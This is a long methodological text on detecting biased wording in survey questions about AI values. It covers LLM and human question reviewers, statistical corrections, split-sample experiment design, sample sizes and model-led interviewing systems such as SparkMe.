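Roberts and colleagues report an average hit rate of 24% for GPT-4 and 51% for the students. The average overstates how well GPT-4 reviews value questions, because it includes problems with recall and calculation, which seldom matter when people say what they think is right. Of the 108 faults the expert found in sensitive wording and implied answers, GPT-4 caught 2 and the students caught 48. GPT-4 also caught only 1 of the 30 questions the expert considered double-barrelled.

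Some of the expert's 108 flags may be false alarms, but false alarms alone probably don't explain such a low score. On the 30-question subset, the other two experts also raised an average of 67% of her bias flags.

On the same subset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a hit rate of 62% for bias risks, compared with 21% for GPT-4 and 42% for the novices. It also raised more flags that the expert had not raised. These results come from one run on 30 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 41-point gap between the two models suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. The paper's record of which models were used is also inconsistent, with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the text but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a note under one table.

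Models sometimes flag more problems than people do. In an earlier study that Roberts and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 applied a shortened QAS to 262 questions. In about 15% of cases they flagged problems that the human expert had not, and in about 5% they missed problems that the expert had flagged. The human's strictness evidently affects the result as much as the model's ability does.

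A test with planted flaws avoids relying on an expert's opinion. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) used 20 questions with deliberate flaws and 7 from the European Social Survey as controls. The best setup found 75% of the known flaws with few false alarms. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the detection rate could be lower in practice.

For now, a model is most useful as a third reviewer alongside two people. Auditors can test it by mixing deliberately faulty questions into the sample, including some that imply a right answer.

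### Correcting a flag rate for missed faults

If a reviewer misses most faults, the share of questions they flag will be too low. Two figures allow a correction. Sensitivity is the share of faulty questions that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound questions that the reviewer leaves alone. The flags are a mixture of real finds and false alarms:

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

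Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a reviewer with GPT-4's sensitivity of 0.24 and an assumed specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of questions. The estimated share of faulty questions is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.24 − 0.05), or about 26%. In a set of 1,000 questions, about 263 would be faulty. The reviewer would correctly flag about 63 of those and mistakenly flag about 37 of the 737 sound ones, for a total of 100.

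The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In this table, the reviewer always flags 10% of questions. The other two sensitivities are the students' and Claude's hit rates.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.24 | Sensitivity 0.51 | Sensitivity 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 42% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.97 | 33% | 15% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 11% | 9% |
| 0.93 | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.90, false alarms alone would account for every flag. A small change in specificity can therefore matter more than the difference between a poor reviewer and a fairly good one. Judged by the first expert's standard, GPT-4 raised 9 false alarms in 349 chances on the five bias risks, a specificity of about 0.97. Using that figure raises the estimate from 26% to 33%.

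The correction also magnifies chance error. With 200 questions, a flag rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Dividing by 0.19 raises this to 22 points, so the estimate of 26% has a range of 4% to 48%, even if the sensitivity and specificity are exactly right.

The correction is useless when the reviewer almost never recognises the fault. For sensitive wording and implied answers together, GPT-4's sensitivity was about 0.02 and its specificity 0.99. The denominator is then about 0.01, so a one-point change in the flag rate would move the estimate by more than 90 points. Even when the correction works, the "true" rate is the rate the reference reviewer would have found, and a more lenient expert would produce a lower one.

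### Checks on the whole set

QAS-99 deals with one question at a time. In *Improving the Question Appraisal System (QAS)*, Schaad, Jans and Scott added a separate review of the whole questionnaire, including whether an earlier question could influence a later one. Sets of value questions need some further counts.

The most important is the share of items where agreement supports the value. Call this share *s*. In the simple model of agreement bias, where *a* is the share of people who agree with anything and *p* the share of the rest who really support the value, measured support becomes *as* + (1 − *a*)*p*, so the error is:

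shift = *a*(*s* − *p*)

In the earlier example, with *a* at 10% and real support at 25%, one-directional statements overstated support by 7.5 points. Reversing a fifth of the items reduces the error to 5.5 points, and reversing half reduces it to 2.5. Some error remains because people who agree with everything score 50% on a balanced set, still above the real 25%. The benefit also depends on the reversed items being fair opposites, which reviewers have to check item by item.

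Reviewers should also count how often the option that favours the value comes first, and how many questions repeat one another. They can add up the directions recorded for individual faults to reveal any consistent lean. Suppose 40 of 100 sampled questions lean, 28 towards autonomy and 12 towards protection. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The result would be evidence of a systematic lean in the wording, but it would not show how much that lean changes answers.

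### The Survey Quality Predictor

*AI for Survey Design* scored its generated items with the Survey Quality Predictor (SQP). According to GESIS's *User Manual for SQP 3.0*, the user codes between 30 and 60 characteristics of a question, such as the number of answer options and the number of words, and the software uses these to predict the question's quality. Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026) trained the current version, described in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions*, on 6,218 attitude questions whose quality other researchers had estimated by asking people about the same things in several formats.

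The estimates rest on a model with three parts:

answer = person's position + method effect + random error

A method effect is a personal habit that a format brings out, such as a tendency to choose favourable answers. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's positions. The quality score is reliability multiplied by validity.

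A high score for reliability, validity or quality does not show that a question is neutral. Suppose that positions contribute 300 units of variation, method effects 100 and random error 225. Reliability is 400/625, or 0.64, validity is 300/400, or 0.75, and quality is their product, 0.48. If a leading phrase raises everyone's answer by 8 points, the average is 8 points too high, but all three scores stay the same because the differences between people do not change.

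Rugg's experiment is a good test case. Its two questions differ only in the words "allow" and "forbid", which both have two syllables, so the software should predict the same quality for both questions. Felderer and colleagues acknowledge that the software does not understand meaning.

Users of the software code whether a question mentions both sides and whether its topic is sensitive, but neither is among the 15 most influential characteristics. The strongest predictors are the topic and the type of concept, which rewording usually leaves unchanged. Predictions are typically off by about 0.07, but the software greatly overestimated the quality of several very poor questions, so a good score is least trustworthy for the worst questions. Its training data come mainly from the European Social Survey, and Felderer and colleagues don't know how well it works on other topics. The software is better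 suited to comparing formats, such as five answer options against seven, than to auditing slant.

### An automated estimate of partisan bias

Kaufman's method tries to predict a question's slant from its words alone. He argues that no political wording is neutral, so a question can only be more liberal or conservative than another. A split-sample experiment can measure this relative bias, but comparing many wordings that way takes thousands of people.

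One researcher collected over eight million speeches and press releases from the US Congress and scored each by how liberal or conservative its author was. A program called Wordscores then scored every word based on who used it. "Undocumented" scored −0.21, on the liberal side, and "become" scored +0.12, on the conservative side. A question's score is a weighted average of its words' scores. A question about a legal way for undocumented immigrants to become citizens scored −0.214, which he calls strongly liberal. However, the word scores he lists for it sum to almost zero, so the result must depend heavily on how the program weights and rescales them.

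To test the method, Kaufman wrote 11 questions on gun control, medical marijuana and refugees, most of which opened with a reason for or against the policy. He randomly assigned them to 1,000 people and ranked the questions within each topic by how liberal the answers were. Twelve political scientists and opinion researchers tried to predict the ranking. He reports that the Wordscores predictions had a correlation of 0.691 with the real ranking, and the experts' predictions −0.159. The ranks in his table give a smaller gap, with correlations of about 0.36 for Wordscores and −0.28 for the experts.

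This test was small, and wording was not the only difference between the gun questions, because one asked about mental health checks and the others about background checks. The clearer finding is that the experts hardly agreed with one another, with an average correlation close to zero on all three topics. A reviewer may recognise that a question contains a one-sided reason and still be unable to predict how people will react to it.

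Kaufman warns that the score for any single pair of questions is very uncertain. He recommends using the method to filter a large pool of questions, then testing those that remain on people. For value questions about AI, the method would need different training texts, because the language of Democrats and Republicans is a poor guide to whether a question slants towards autonomy or protection. Researchers could try texts by people known to favour each side, but they would have to validate the new scores with their own experiment.

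### Rewriting the autonomy question

When reviewers remove a fault, they can easily change the question's subject without noticing. These four rewrites fix progressively more of the faults in "Do you agree that AI systems should always respect people's autonomy?"

| Rewrite | Faults it addresses | What changes in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Should AI systems always respect people's autonomy?" | Explicit request for agreement | Almost nothing |
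| "How often should AI systems respect people's autonomy: always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never?" | "Always" as the only standard; no room for "it depends" | Asks how far the principle extends, instead of whether it has exceptions |
| "When a person's choice could harm only that person, which should matter more to an AI system: the person's freedom to choose, preventing the harm, or both equally?" | Technical term; missing competing value | Asks about priority between two values, and leaves out choices that harm others |
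| "An adult asks an AI assistant to help plan a week-long fast. It warns that this could be dangerous, but the person wants to go ahead. Should it help with the plan or decline to help?" | Abstract language; reliance on an opinion people may not have | Asks for a verdict on one case |

The shortest rewrite keeps the meaning because it fixes little. People can still say yes out of habit, and "respect" still makes one side sound better. The "how often" version separates people who allow no exceptions from those who allow a few. Someone who thinks an AI system should intervene only to prevent a suicide might have answered either yes or no to the original, but can now choose "usually". But "usually" is still vague, because it could mean on most occasions or in most kinds of situation.

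A question that compares freedom with preventing harm asks people to weigh one against the other. Both phrases are attractive, so neither side has an obvious advantage, but "both equally" is an easy answer for anyone who doesn't want to choose. The question also doesn't measure how much people value autonomy in absolute terms, because someone who cares deeply about both values will give the same answer as someone who cares little about either.

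The fasting question is the easiest to picture, and people can answer it without having thought about autonomy before. It also separates warning from obstruction, since many people would think a warning is compatible with respecting someone's choice. But answers will partly reflect what people think of fasting and whether they trust the assistant's warning. A researcher would need several cases, on money and relationships as well as health, to draw conclusions about autonomy in general. The new wording also needs a "no opinion" option and a second round of coding, because "decline", for example, is gentler than "refuse" and may make that answer more acceptable.

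The comparison of freedom and harm suits a dataset that describes people's general priorities, while a set of concrete cases is more useful for deciding how an assistant should behave. Researchers can't treat the answers as interchangeable, because the original question could be about leaving people alone, whereas the fasting question is about helping them. Someone can believe that adults have every right to fast for a week and still think that an AI assistant should not plan the fast for them.

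## Testing the wording on people

To find out whether "decline" gets different answers from "refuse", researchers have to test both words on people. They usually start by interviewing a few people about how they understood the question, then run a split-sample experiment on many more.

### Cognitive interviews

In a cognitive interview, a person answers a draft question and explains how they understood it and reached their answer. The interviewer may ask them to think aloud or follow up with a probe such as "What did you take 'autonomy' to mean here?" An open probe like this is safer than a leading one such as "Were you thinking of privacy?", which encourages the person to say yes.

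These interviews are good at catching misunderstandings that a reviewer may never have considered. For example, someone might assume that the person in the fasting question has an eating disorder. Interviewers deliberately choose a varied group because they want to find problems and don't need to estimate how common those problems are. The University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007) gives 5 to 15 interviews per round as common practice, while CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing* gives 20 to 50 as a typical sample.

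Five interviews are probably too few to reveal most wording problems. In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) took 60 questions from major surveys and deliberately worsened the wording of each. Ten interviewers then held nine interviews each, which revealed 210 different problems. On average, random samples of five of these interviews revealed fewer than a quarter of the problems, samples of 20 revealed half, and samples of 50 revealed 80%. Even among the most serious problems, about a fifth had less than a 50% chance of turning up in 25 interviews.

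The true coverage may be even lower, because the 210 problems include only those that came up in the 90 interviews. But some of the 210 may be false alarms that would never change an answer.

Blair and Conrad also give a formula for the chance of seeing a problem at least once in *n* interviews:

chance = 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the share of people who have the problem and *d* is the chance that the interviewer notices it when it occurs. The table assumes that *d* is 0.5.

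| Interviews | Problem affects 10% of people | Problem affects 30% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 56% |
| 15 | 54% | 91% |
| 30 | 79% | 99% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99% |

Fifteen interviews will therefore usually reveal a common misreading of "autonomy", but will miss a rarer one almost half the time.

More interviews don't help much with a fault that people can't describe. Someone who says yes out of habit can usually give a reason afterwards, and few people will notice that the word "respect" influenced them. Blair and Conrad point out that people with a settled judgement have little to report about how they reached it. Cognitive interviews can also encourage people to give answers that make them look good to the interviewer, which is a bias the researcher hopes to avoid.

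Interviews also can't show how much a problem affects the results. Fowler (2004), in *More on the Value of Split Ballots*, compared pairs of questions after a round of cognitive interviews. People reported doing strenuous tasks at home on an average of 4.7 days in the past month when the question included examples, such as chopping wood, and 2.7 days when it didn't. But listing kinds of dentist in a question about dental visits made no significant difference. Fowler doubts that even a skilled question writer could have predicted both results.

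### A pair of versions for each fault

A split-sample experiment needs two versions that differ only in the suspected fault. These are possible pairs for the four main biases:

| Bias | The two versions | Sign of a fault | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | "An AI system should put a person's freedom ahead of their safety", or the same statement with "freedom" and "safety" swapped | The two agreement figures add up to well over 100% | People may misread one version |
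| Leading wording | "Should an AI system meddle when someone stops taking medication?", or the same question with "step in" | More people say no to "meddle" | "Meddle" and "step in" may suggest different actions |
| Order effect | The fasting question before or after a general question about freedom and harm | Answers to either question depend on the order | The earlier question may clarify the later one |
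| Social desirability bias | People enter their answer privately, or read it aloud to an interviewer | Answers depend on privacy | Private answers may be more careless |

Researchers can test some of the other explanations. For the medication question, a few cognitive interviews on each version would show whether people picture the same action in both. If "meddle" makes them think of hiding someone's car keys and "step in" makes them think of calling a doctor, the experiment has compared two questions with different meanings.

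The privacy test needs the most care. Everyone should read the question on the same kind of screen, and researchers should recruit everyone before assigning them to a group. Otherwise a difference between the groups could come from the format or from who agreed to take part. A list experiment also protects privacy, but it needs a large sample. *The Impact of Social Desirability Bias on Conspiracy Belief Measurement Across Cultures* used a similar design with 8,290 people in seven countries and found that people underreported their belief in conspiracy theories.

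Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, strongly prefers giving each person only one version, even though giving everyone both might seem more efficient, because the first answer can affect the second. People may want to look consistent, or may assume that nobody would ask the same thing twice and look for a difference in meaning. For example, someone who has just said how satisfied they are with life may interpret a question about how happy they are as a question about their mood. One study suggests that 20 minutes between versions is enough for people to forget the first, but Krosnick doubts that this holds for memorable questions. The first question may even change what people believe. Clifford and Sullivan, in *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs*, found that answering a standard question about a conspiracy theory made people more likely to endorse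 the theory a week later.

One person can still answer questions on several topics, provided that they see only one version of each.

### How large a difference counts

With enough respondents, almost any change in wording will produce a statistically significant difference. The team therefore has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter for its use of the answers. If it wants to know which of two values most people put first, a 5-point shift could reverse the conclusion when opinion is nearly even. If it only wants to separate very popular principles from very unpopular ones, a 10-point shift may be tolerable.

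Suppose the limit is 5 points and the margin of error on the difference is 3.5. A difference of 9 points counts as a fault, because even the low end of the range, 5.5, is over the limit. With a difference of 1 point, the question passes, because the whole range, −2.5 to 4.5, is within the limit. A difference of 4 points is inconclusive, even though it is statistically significant, because the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.5.

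The number of people needed for each version is:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

Here *p* is the share who give the answer in question, and *δ* is the difference to detect, as a proportion. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. When *p* is near 50%, the formula gives these results:

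| Difference to detect | People per version | Total for two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | About 100 | 200 |
| 10 points | About 390 | 780 |
| 5 points | About 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 | 19,600 |

Halving the difference a test must detect quadruples the sample it needs. Detecting the average order effect of 2.2 points that Holbrook and colleagues found in Gallup surveys would take about 8,100 people per version. Testing whether a new wording reduces social desirability bias also takes a large sample, because it means comparing the effect of privacy under the old wording with its effect under the new one. Detecting a 10-point difference between those effects would take about 785 people in each of four groups.

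Most of Fowler's comparisons had only about 75 people per version, enough to reliably detect differences of 23 points or more. On the dental question, 60% and 57% reported a visit in the past six months, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so the result doesn't prove that the examples had no effect. Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With 75 people per version, a true 5-point effect reaches significance only if chance inflates it to about 16 points.

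### Who is answering

The source of the respondents can matter as much as their number. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated Hill and Roberts's experiment in August 2025 with two commercial panels. The average gap between positive and negative versions of a question was 11.7 points on the original platform and 4.9 on a panel with better response quality. A researcher who used only the first panel might reject a question for a fault that is less than half as large among more careful respondents.

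Some of the answers may not come from people. According to DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent and concluded that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings overstate the danger and confuse separate risks, though one of these researchers works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which banning copy-and-paste and showing questions as images reduced the estimated use of language models but did not end it.

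People who answer the same way whatever the wording make a wording effect harder to detect. If they are 20% of respondents, a 10-point effect shrinks to 8 points, and the sample needed to detect it rises from 390 per version to about 610.

Krosnick gives the example of a wording effect that occurs only among people who did not finish high school. If the sample contains few of them, the unweighted average may hide the effect. Weighting the sample to match the population restores their share but makes the estimate less precise, so the team should decide beforehand whether it wants to know about these respondents or about the whole population.

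### Sampling questions as well as people

An experiment on one question can show that the question is faulty, but not that the model that wrote it tends to write faulty questions. Adding participants doesn't change this, because the model's next question might be fine.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that researchers who want to generalise to new people and new materials must treat both as samples. If they ignore the variation between materials, they will too often report effects that disappear with different materials. Adding people can't make up for having too few questions. In one field the paper cites, studies averaged 80 people but only 12 items.

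As an example, suppose that a team takes a random sample of 40 model-written questions and tests two wordings of each, with 200 people per version. When answers are near 50%, the difference for a single question has a standard error of 5 points:

√(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05

The true effect also varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of, say, 6 points. The standard error of the average effect over all 40 questions is then:

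√(5² + 6²) / √40 ≈ 1.2 points

An average effect of 3 points would therefore be clearly distinguishable from zero. Even with an unlimited number of people, the standard error would be 0.95 points (6/√40), and only more questions could reduce it below that. The table shows four ways to allocate the same 16,000 answers.

| Questions | People per version | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
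| 1 | 8,000 | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 800 | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 200 | 1.2 points |
| 160 | 50 | 0.9 points |

If each person answers ten questions, collecting 16,000 answers requires 1,600 people. They don't all need to see the same ten. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* reports simulations in which small effects required over 100 items, more than one person can answer without tiring. Giving each person a random subset avoids this. The computer should also choose the version of each question separately, so that nobody sees only reversed statements.

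Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that researchers often need only five to ten well-chosen items rather than a large sample, because their main worry should be whether the effect occurs for the supposed reason. He re-examined a study in which people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret. The study had 20 pairs of stories, and in each pair the person acted deliberately in one story and by accident in the other. The largest effect came from the pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get him help, whereas the study was about wrongdoing. Adding more stories with the same flaw would have made the wrong explanation look more certain.

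The two positions suit different aims. To find out whether the word "meddle" changes answers, a researcher can pick a few pairs that differ in little else. To judge how well a model writes questions, the researcher needs a random sample of its questions, including the awkward ones, because choosing the cleanest would hide the faults. In either case, the researcher should choose the questions by a written procedure. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis complain that psychologists usually choose their materials unsystematically and don't record how.

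### Comparing a model with human writers

Finding agreement bias in a model's statements doesn't show that the model writes worse ones than people do. That takes a design that crosses the author, human or model, with the direction of the wording:

1. Draw 40 topics at random from the subjects that the value dataset has to cover.
2. Give the model and the human writers the same brief, asking for one statement per topic that supports a given value.
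3. Have an editor who doesn't know the authors write a reversed item for every statement, following one set of rules.
4. Randomly assign each respondent one of the four versions of a topic, and repeat this for ten topics.

These invented results show what the design can reveal:

| Author | Agree with the original | Agree with the reversal | Amount over 100% | Average support for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
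| Human | 62% | 46% | 8 points | 58% |
| Model | 70% | 45% | 15 points | 62.5% |

The amount over 100% is the earlier formula's estimate of agreement bias, and it is 7 points higher for the model's questions. Average support combines agreement with the original and disagreement with the reversal, so agreement bias raises the first figure and lowers the second. Average support is 4.5 points higher for the model's questions, which could mean that their wording leans towards the value or that they use cases that are easier to agree with. People who read the questions would have to judge which is more likely.

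With 200 people per version and the same spread of 6 points among each author's questions, the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points and a 95% range of roughly 3.6 to 10.4. The design could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. Matching the topics makes the estimate more precise if people agree more with statements on some topics, whoever writes them. But the experiment requires 32,000 answers, or 3,200 people answering ten questions each.

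Who writes the reversals affects what the test measures. If a single editor writes them all, their quality stays even, but the test can't show whether an author would have left out reversed items altogether, as ChatGPT did in ACT's comparison. A team that cares about whole questionnaires should ask each author for a complete set and compare the sets unedited.

If one person writes all the human statements, the result reflects that person as much as people in general. It would be better to have ten writers cover four topics each. The model's statements should likewise come from several reasonable prompts.

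### Which human questions to compare with

The human questions can come from established scales, from experts writing new ones, or from ordinary staff. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) compared validated psychological tests with alternatives from a language model. This is a demanding standard, because test developers have usually tried out many items and dropped the weak ones, while a model's first draft hasn't been tested this way. If the model's questions do worse, the cause may be the lack of testing rather than the writing.

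An established scale is still the right comparison for a researcher who would otherwise use it. For a company whose staff would otherwise write the questions in an afternoon, the right comparison is the staff's questions, which a model could beat while falling well short of an expert. The fairest test of writing ability is a comparison with new questions that experts write to the same brief and in the same time. Using new questions also avoids a problem with famous scales, which the model may have copied. Including both experts and ordinary writers raises the cost by half, but it prevents researchers from claiming that a model writes "as well as humans" when it has matched only people writing in a hurry.

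### Effects that cancel, and false alarms

An average can hide large effects in opposite directions. Simonsohn re-examined a study in which students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. On average, pose made no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% and 22%). Yet they chose one man 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and 13% when it was expansive, and about half of the individual effects were statistically significant.

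In the example with 40 questions, suppose that the average effect is zero and the true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. About 16 of the 40 questions would then shift answers by more than 5 points. A report should therefore plot the effect for each question beside the average.

Some of the spread in such a plot is due to chance. Each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, so the 40 estimates would differ even if the wording had no effect. If their standard deviation is 7.8 points, the true spread is about √(7.8² − 5²), or 6 points.

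Effects can also cancel out within a single question if the wording pushes some people towards yes and others towards no. Krosnick notes that if each person sees only one version, a researcher can't tell whose answers would have changed. Comparing groups helps only if the researcher already has a good idea which groups will react differently.

Testing every question separately produces false alarms. If the wording had no effect on any of 40 questions, testing each at the 5% level would still flag two on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 people per version, a difference would then have to reach about 16 percentage points to be flagged, so the test would miss most real faults. A more practical approach is to use the average effect as the one main test, treat the largest individual differences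 as provisional, and retest those questions on new people. The second estimates will usually be smaller, because chance tends to inflate the differences that look largest in the first test.

All this works only if the team can't choose its main test after seeing the results. Before collecting data, it should register a dated plan with the full text of every version, the main test, the threshold for a fault, the sample size, the groups it will compare and the rules for excluding people. If a reversed item confuses people and they then fail an attention check, excluding them removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure, so the check should come before the wording being tested. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* avoided this problem by registering that its new experiments would exclude nobody.

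### With a few hundred respondents

Question experiments by US statistical agencies have ranged from about 500 participants to as many as 60,000, according to CDC slides. A team with 400 participants can't match the larger experiments, but it can still learn a good deal if it limits itself to one main question.

It could start with 15 to 20 cognitive interviews in two rounds and fix the obvious misunderstandings between rounds. It should correct plain faults, such as a missing answer option, without waiting for an experiment to prove them harmful. It can then use the 400 respondents to test for the bias that seems most likely across the whole set, which for agree/disagree statements is agreement bias.

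If all 400 people answer the same ten questions, 200 see each version of a question, and the average effect has a standard error of 2.5 points. If each person answers a random ten out of 40, only 50 see each version, but the standard error falls to 1.8. The team could then reliably detect an average effect of about 5 points. It couldn't tell which of the 40 questions caused the effect, because the margin of error for each would be about 20 points.

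A sample of this size is too small to compare the model with the human writers. The full design with 40 topics would have 25 people per version and could detect only differences of about 10 points or more. A team that needs to test one important question can instead buy space on a shared survey, in which several clients pay to put questions to the same large sample. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes several split-sample experiments that NORC ran this way, and presents the method as an option for projects without the time or money for a separate pilot study.

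## Checking questions a model writes during an interview

A split-sample experiment compares fixed wordings, but an interview led by a model may not have any, because the model writes each question after reading the previous answer. The model also chooses the order of topics, which part of an answer to pursue and the words used to summarize that answer.

Even a tightly restricted system makes some of these choices. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbot a fixed list of main questions. One part of the system reworded them to fit earlier answers, another skipped any that the person seemed to have answered already, and a third wrote the follow-ups.

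The paper's sample chat shows how easily a follow-up question can go wrong, whoever writes it. A person guesses that they were about 20 when they first thought about the green transition. The interviewer then asks what "specific event or experience at the age of 20" led to this. The person hadn't mentioned an event and may have become interested gradually, but the question makes that hard to say. A text review of the main questions would miss this fault because it appears only in the transcript.

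### When people confirm the model's reading

A confirmation question states the interviewer's reading of an answer and asks the respondent, who knows best what they meant, whether it is right. This can catch misreadings, but respondents may also accept a wrong reading because of the agreement bias found in ordinary surveys.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested this in an online survey of 1,800 Americans. For a random third of respondents, a chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked the person to confirm the category with a yes or no. If the chatbot found no category, the person chose one from a list. Three human coders later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question using the same codebook.

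| Subject of the question | Chatbot's categories that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's categories that coders accepted | Implied share of wrong categories confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% | 88% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% | 82% |
| Main occupation | 92% | 78% | 64% |

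The last column assumes that the coders were always right and that respondents confirmed every correct category. It then follows that:

share of wrong categories confirmed = (confirmed − correct) / (1 − correct)

Respondents also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of answers.

Barari and colleagues see these gaps as a sign of agreement bias. That is probably part of the explanation, but the last column suggests it isn't all of it. In ordinary surveys, about 10% of people agree with a statement whatever it says, so it is hard to believe that 82% would accept a plainly wrong name for their favourite news source. Many of the chatbot's errors were probably near misses, since people who rejected a category often picked a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. Respondents also knew what they had meant, while coders had only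 a few typed words. Somebody who writes "the border" can rightly confirm "immigration" even if a cautious coder would choose "none of the above".

The errors distorted the totals less than they distorted individual answers. The popularity of each category correlated strongly (0.75 to 0.88) with results from the other versions of the survey, so a researcher may still get a reasonable ranking of the issues Americans care about. But a developer who trains a model on individual answers also trains it on the wrong labels, each marked as confirmed by the respondent.

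The survey ran in July 2024 with a chatbot from the GPT-3 family that was already old when the results came out. It received the category names but no examples. A current model would presumably misread fewer answers, so respondents would have fewer mistakes to confirm. But their willingness to agree doesn't depend only on the model's accuracy, and they may find a misreading harder to reject when it is fluently worded.

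### Approving a value statement

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method of collecting people's values to guide AI systems, a chatbot talks with each person, drafts a statement of the value behind their answers and asks them to approve it.

Suppose someone answers the fasting question with "It should warn me and then let me decide," and the chatbot drafts the statement "You value each person's freedom to shape their own life." Most people would probably accept that description of themselves because it is flattering and roughly right, but it leaves out the warning. Someone who mainly wants the truth from an AI system might approve it as readily as someone who mainly wants to be left alone.

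Approval is harder to interpret here than in Barari and colleagues' survey. Their respondents could choose another category from a list, whereas someone who rejects a drafted value has to find better words for it on the spot. Social desirability bias may also lead people to approve a statement because it sounds noble. But a person who has just discussed a subject for ten minutes has more to compare the draft with than someone who typed three words about the economy. Because of these differences, we can't use the survey to estimate how many drafted values people would wrongly approve, though it shows that a high approval rate is poor evidence that the drafts are accurate.

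### How often model interviewers lead people

The most direct count of leading questions comes from Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*. SparkMe is an interviewing system that plans ahead. After every two questions it simulates three possible continuations, complete with invented answers, and favours the one with the highest score:

score = α × planned topics covered − β × questions asked + γ × new themes found

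Researchers set the three weights. No term in the score penalises a leading question, although the paper notes that users could add further considerations.

Seventy workers in seven professions talked about AI in their jobs with a language-model interviewer, half with SparkMe and half with a rival system, MimiTalk. Another language model rated the interviewers' questions. Its instructions defined a leading question as an utterance that "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response". The final scale ran from 1 (strongly leading) to 3 (not leading).

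| System | Average rating | Questions rated 1 | Largest possible share of leading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparkMe | 2.958 | 2 | 4.2% |
| MimiTalk | 2.973 | 3 | 2.7% |

The last column is calculated from the averages. A question rated 2 falls one point short of 3 and a question rated 1 falls two points short, so an average shortfall of 0.042 means that at most 4.2% of questions were rated below 3. This is reassuring, but at that maximum rate an interview of 40 questions would still include one or two leading questions.

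The count may be too low. SparkMe's rater was a model, and GPT-4 had missed all 70 implied right answers that an expert found in draft survey questions. The rubric is also lenient, because a question counts as strongly leading only if the reply gives reason to doubt that it reflects the person's own experience. A question that sways someone without the reply showing it therefore gets a milder rating. Even the questions with the lowest ratings are surprisingly mild. One asks a data scientist whether AI has made existing skills more valuable or less necessary, which at least names both possibilities. Either the interviews contained nothing worse, or the rater was poor at identifying the worst questions.

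Five researchers with experience of qualitative interviewing or related work also read 20 of the transcripts. They rated how well each system left answers to the participant on a five-point scale, where 3 meant occasional mildly leading wording and 4 meant almost none. SparkMe scored 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers commented that some of SparkMe's questions were "highly framed". They also rated SparkMe much higher for building on what people said (4.00 against 2.95). The two results may be connected, because an interviewer who follows up closely has to describe what the person said, and may add something the person didn't say.

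A trial run with a simulated lawyer shows how this can happen. SparkMe's planner invented a reply in which the lawyer used AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". The interviewer then invited the lawyer to think of AI as a stress test, and the lawyer's reply began, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". Unless the phrase had come up earlier, it came from the interviewer, but an analyst who read only the answers would credit it to the lawyer.

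A model may not follow its instructions during an interview. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, told a voice interviewer based on GPT-4o to ask one question at a time. In 15 interviews with students, 28.7% of the turns that contained a question contained at least two. The students often answered the first and ignored the rest. If a model is told to avoid leading questions, the questions it asks still need to be checked for leading wording.

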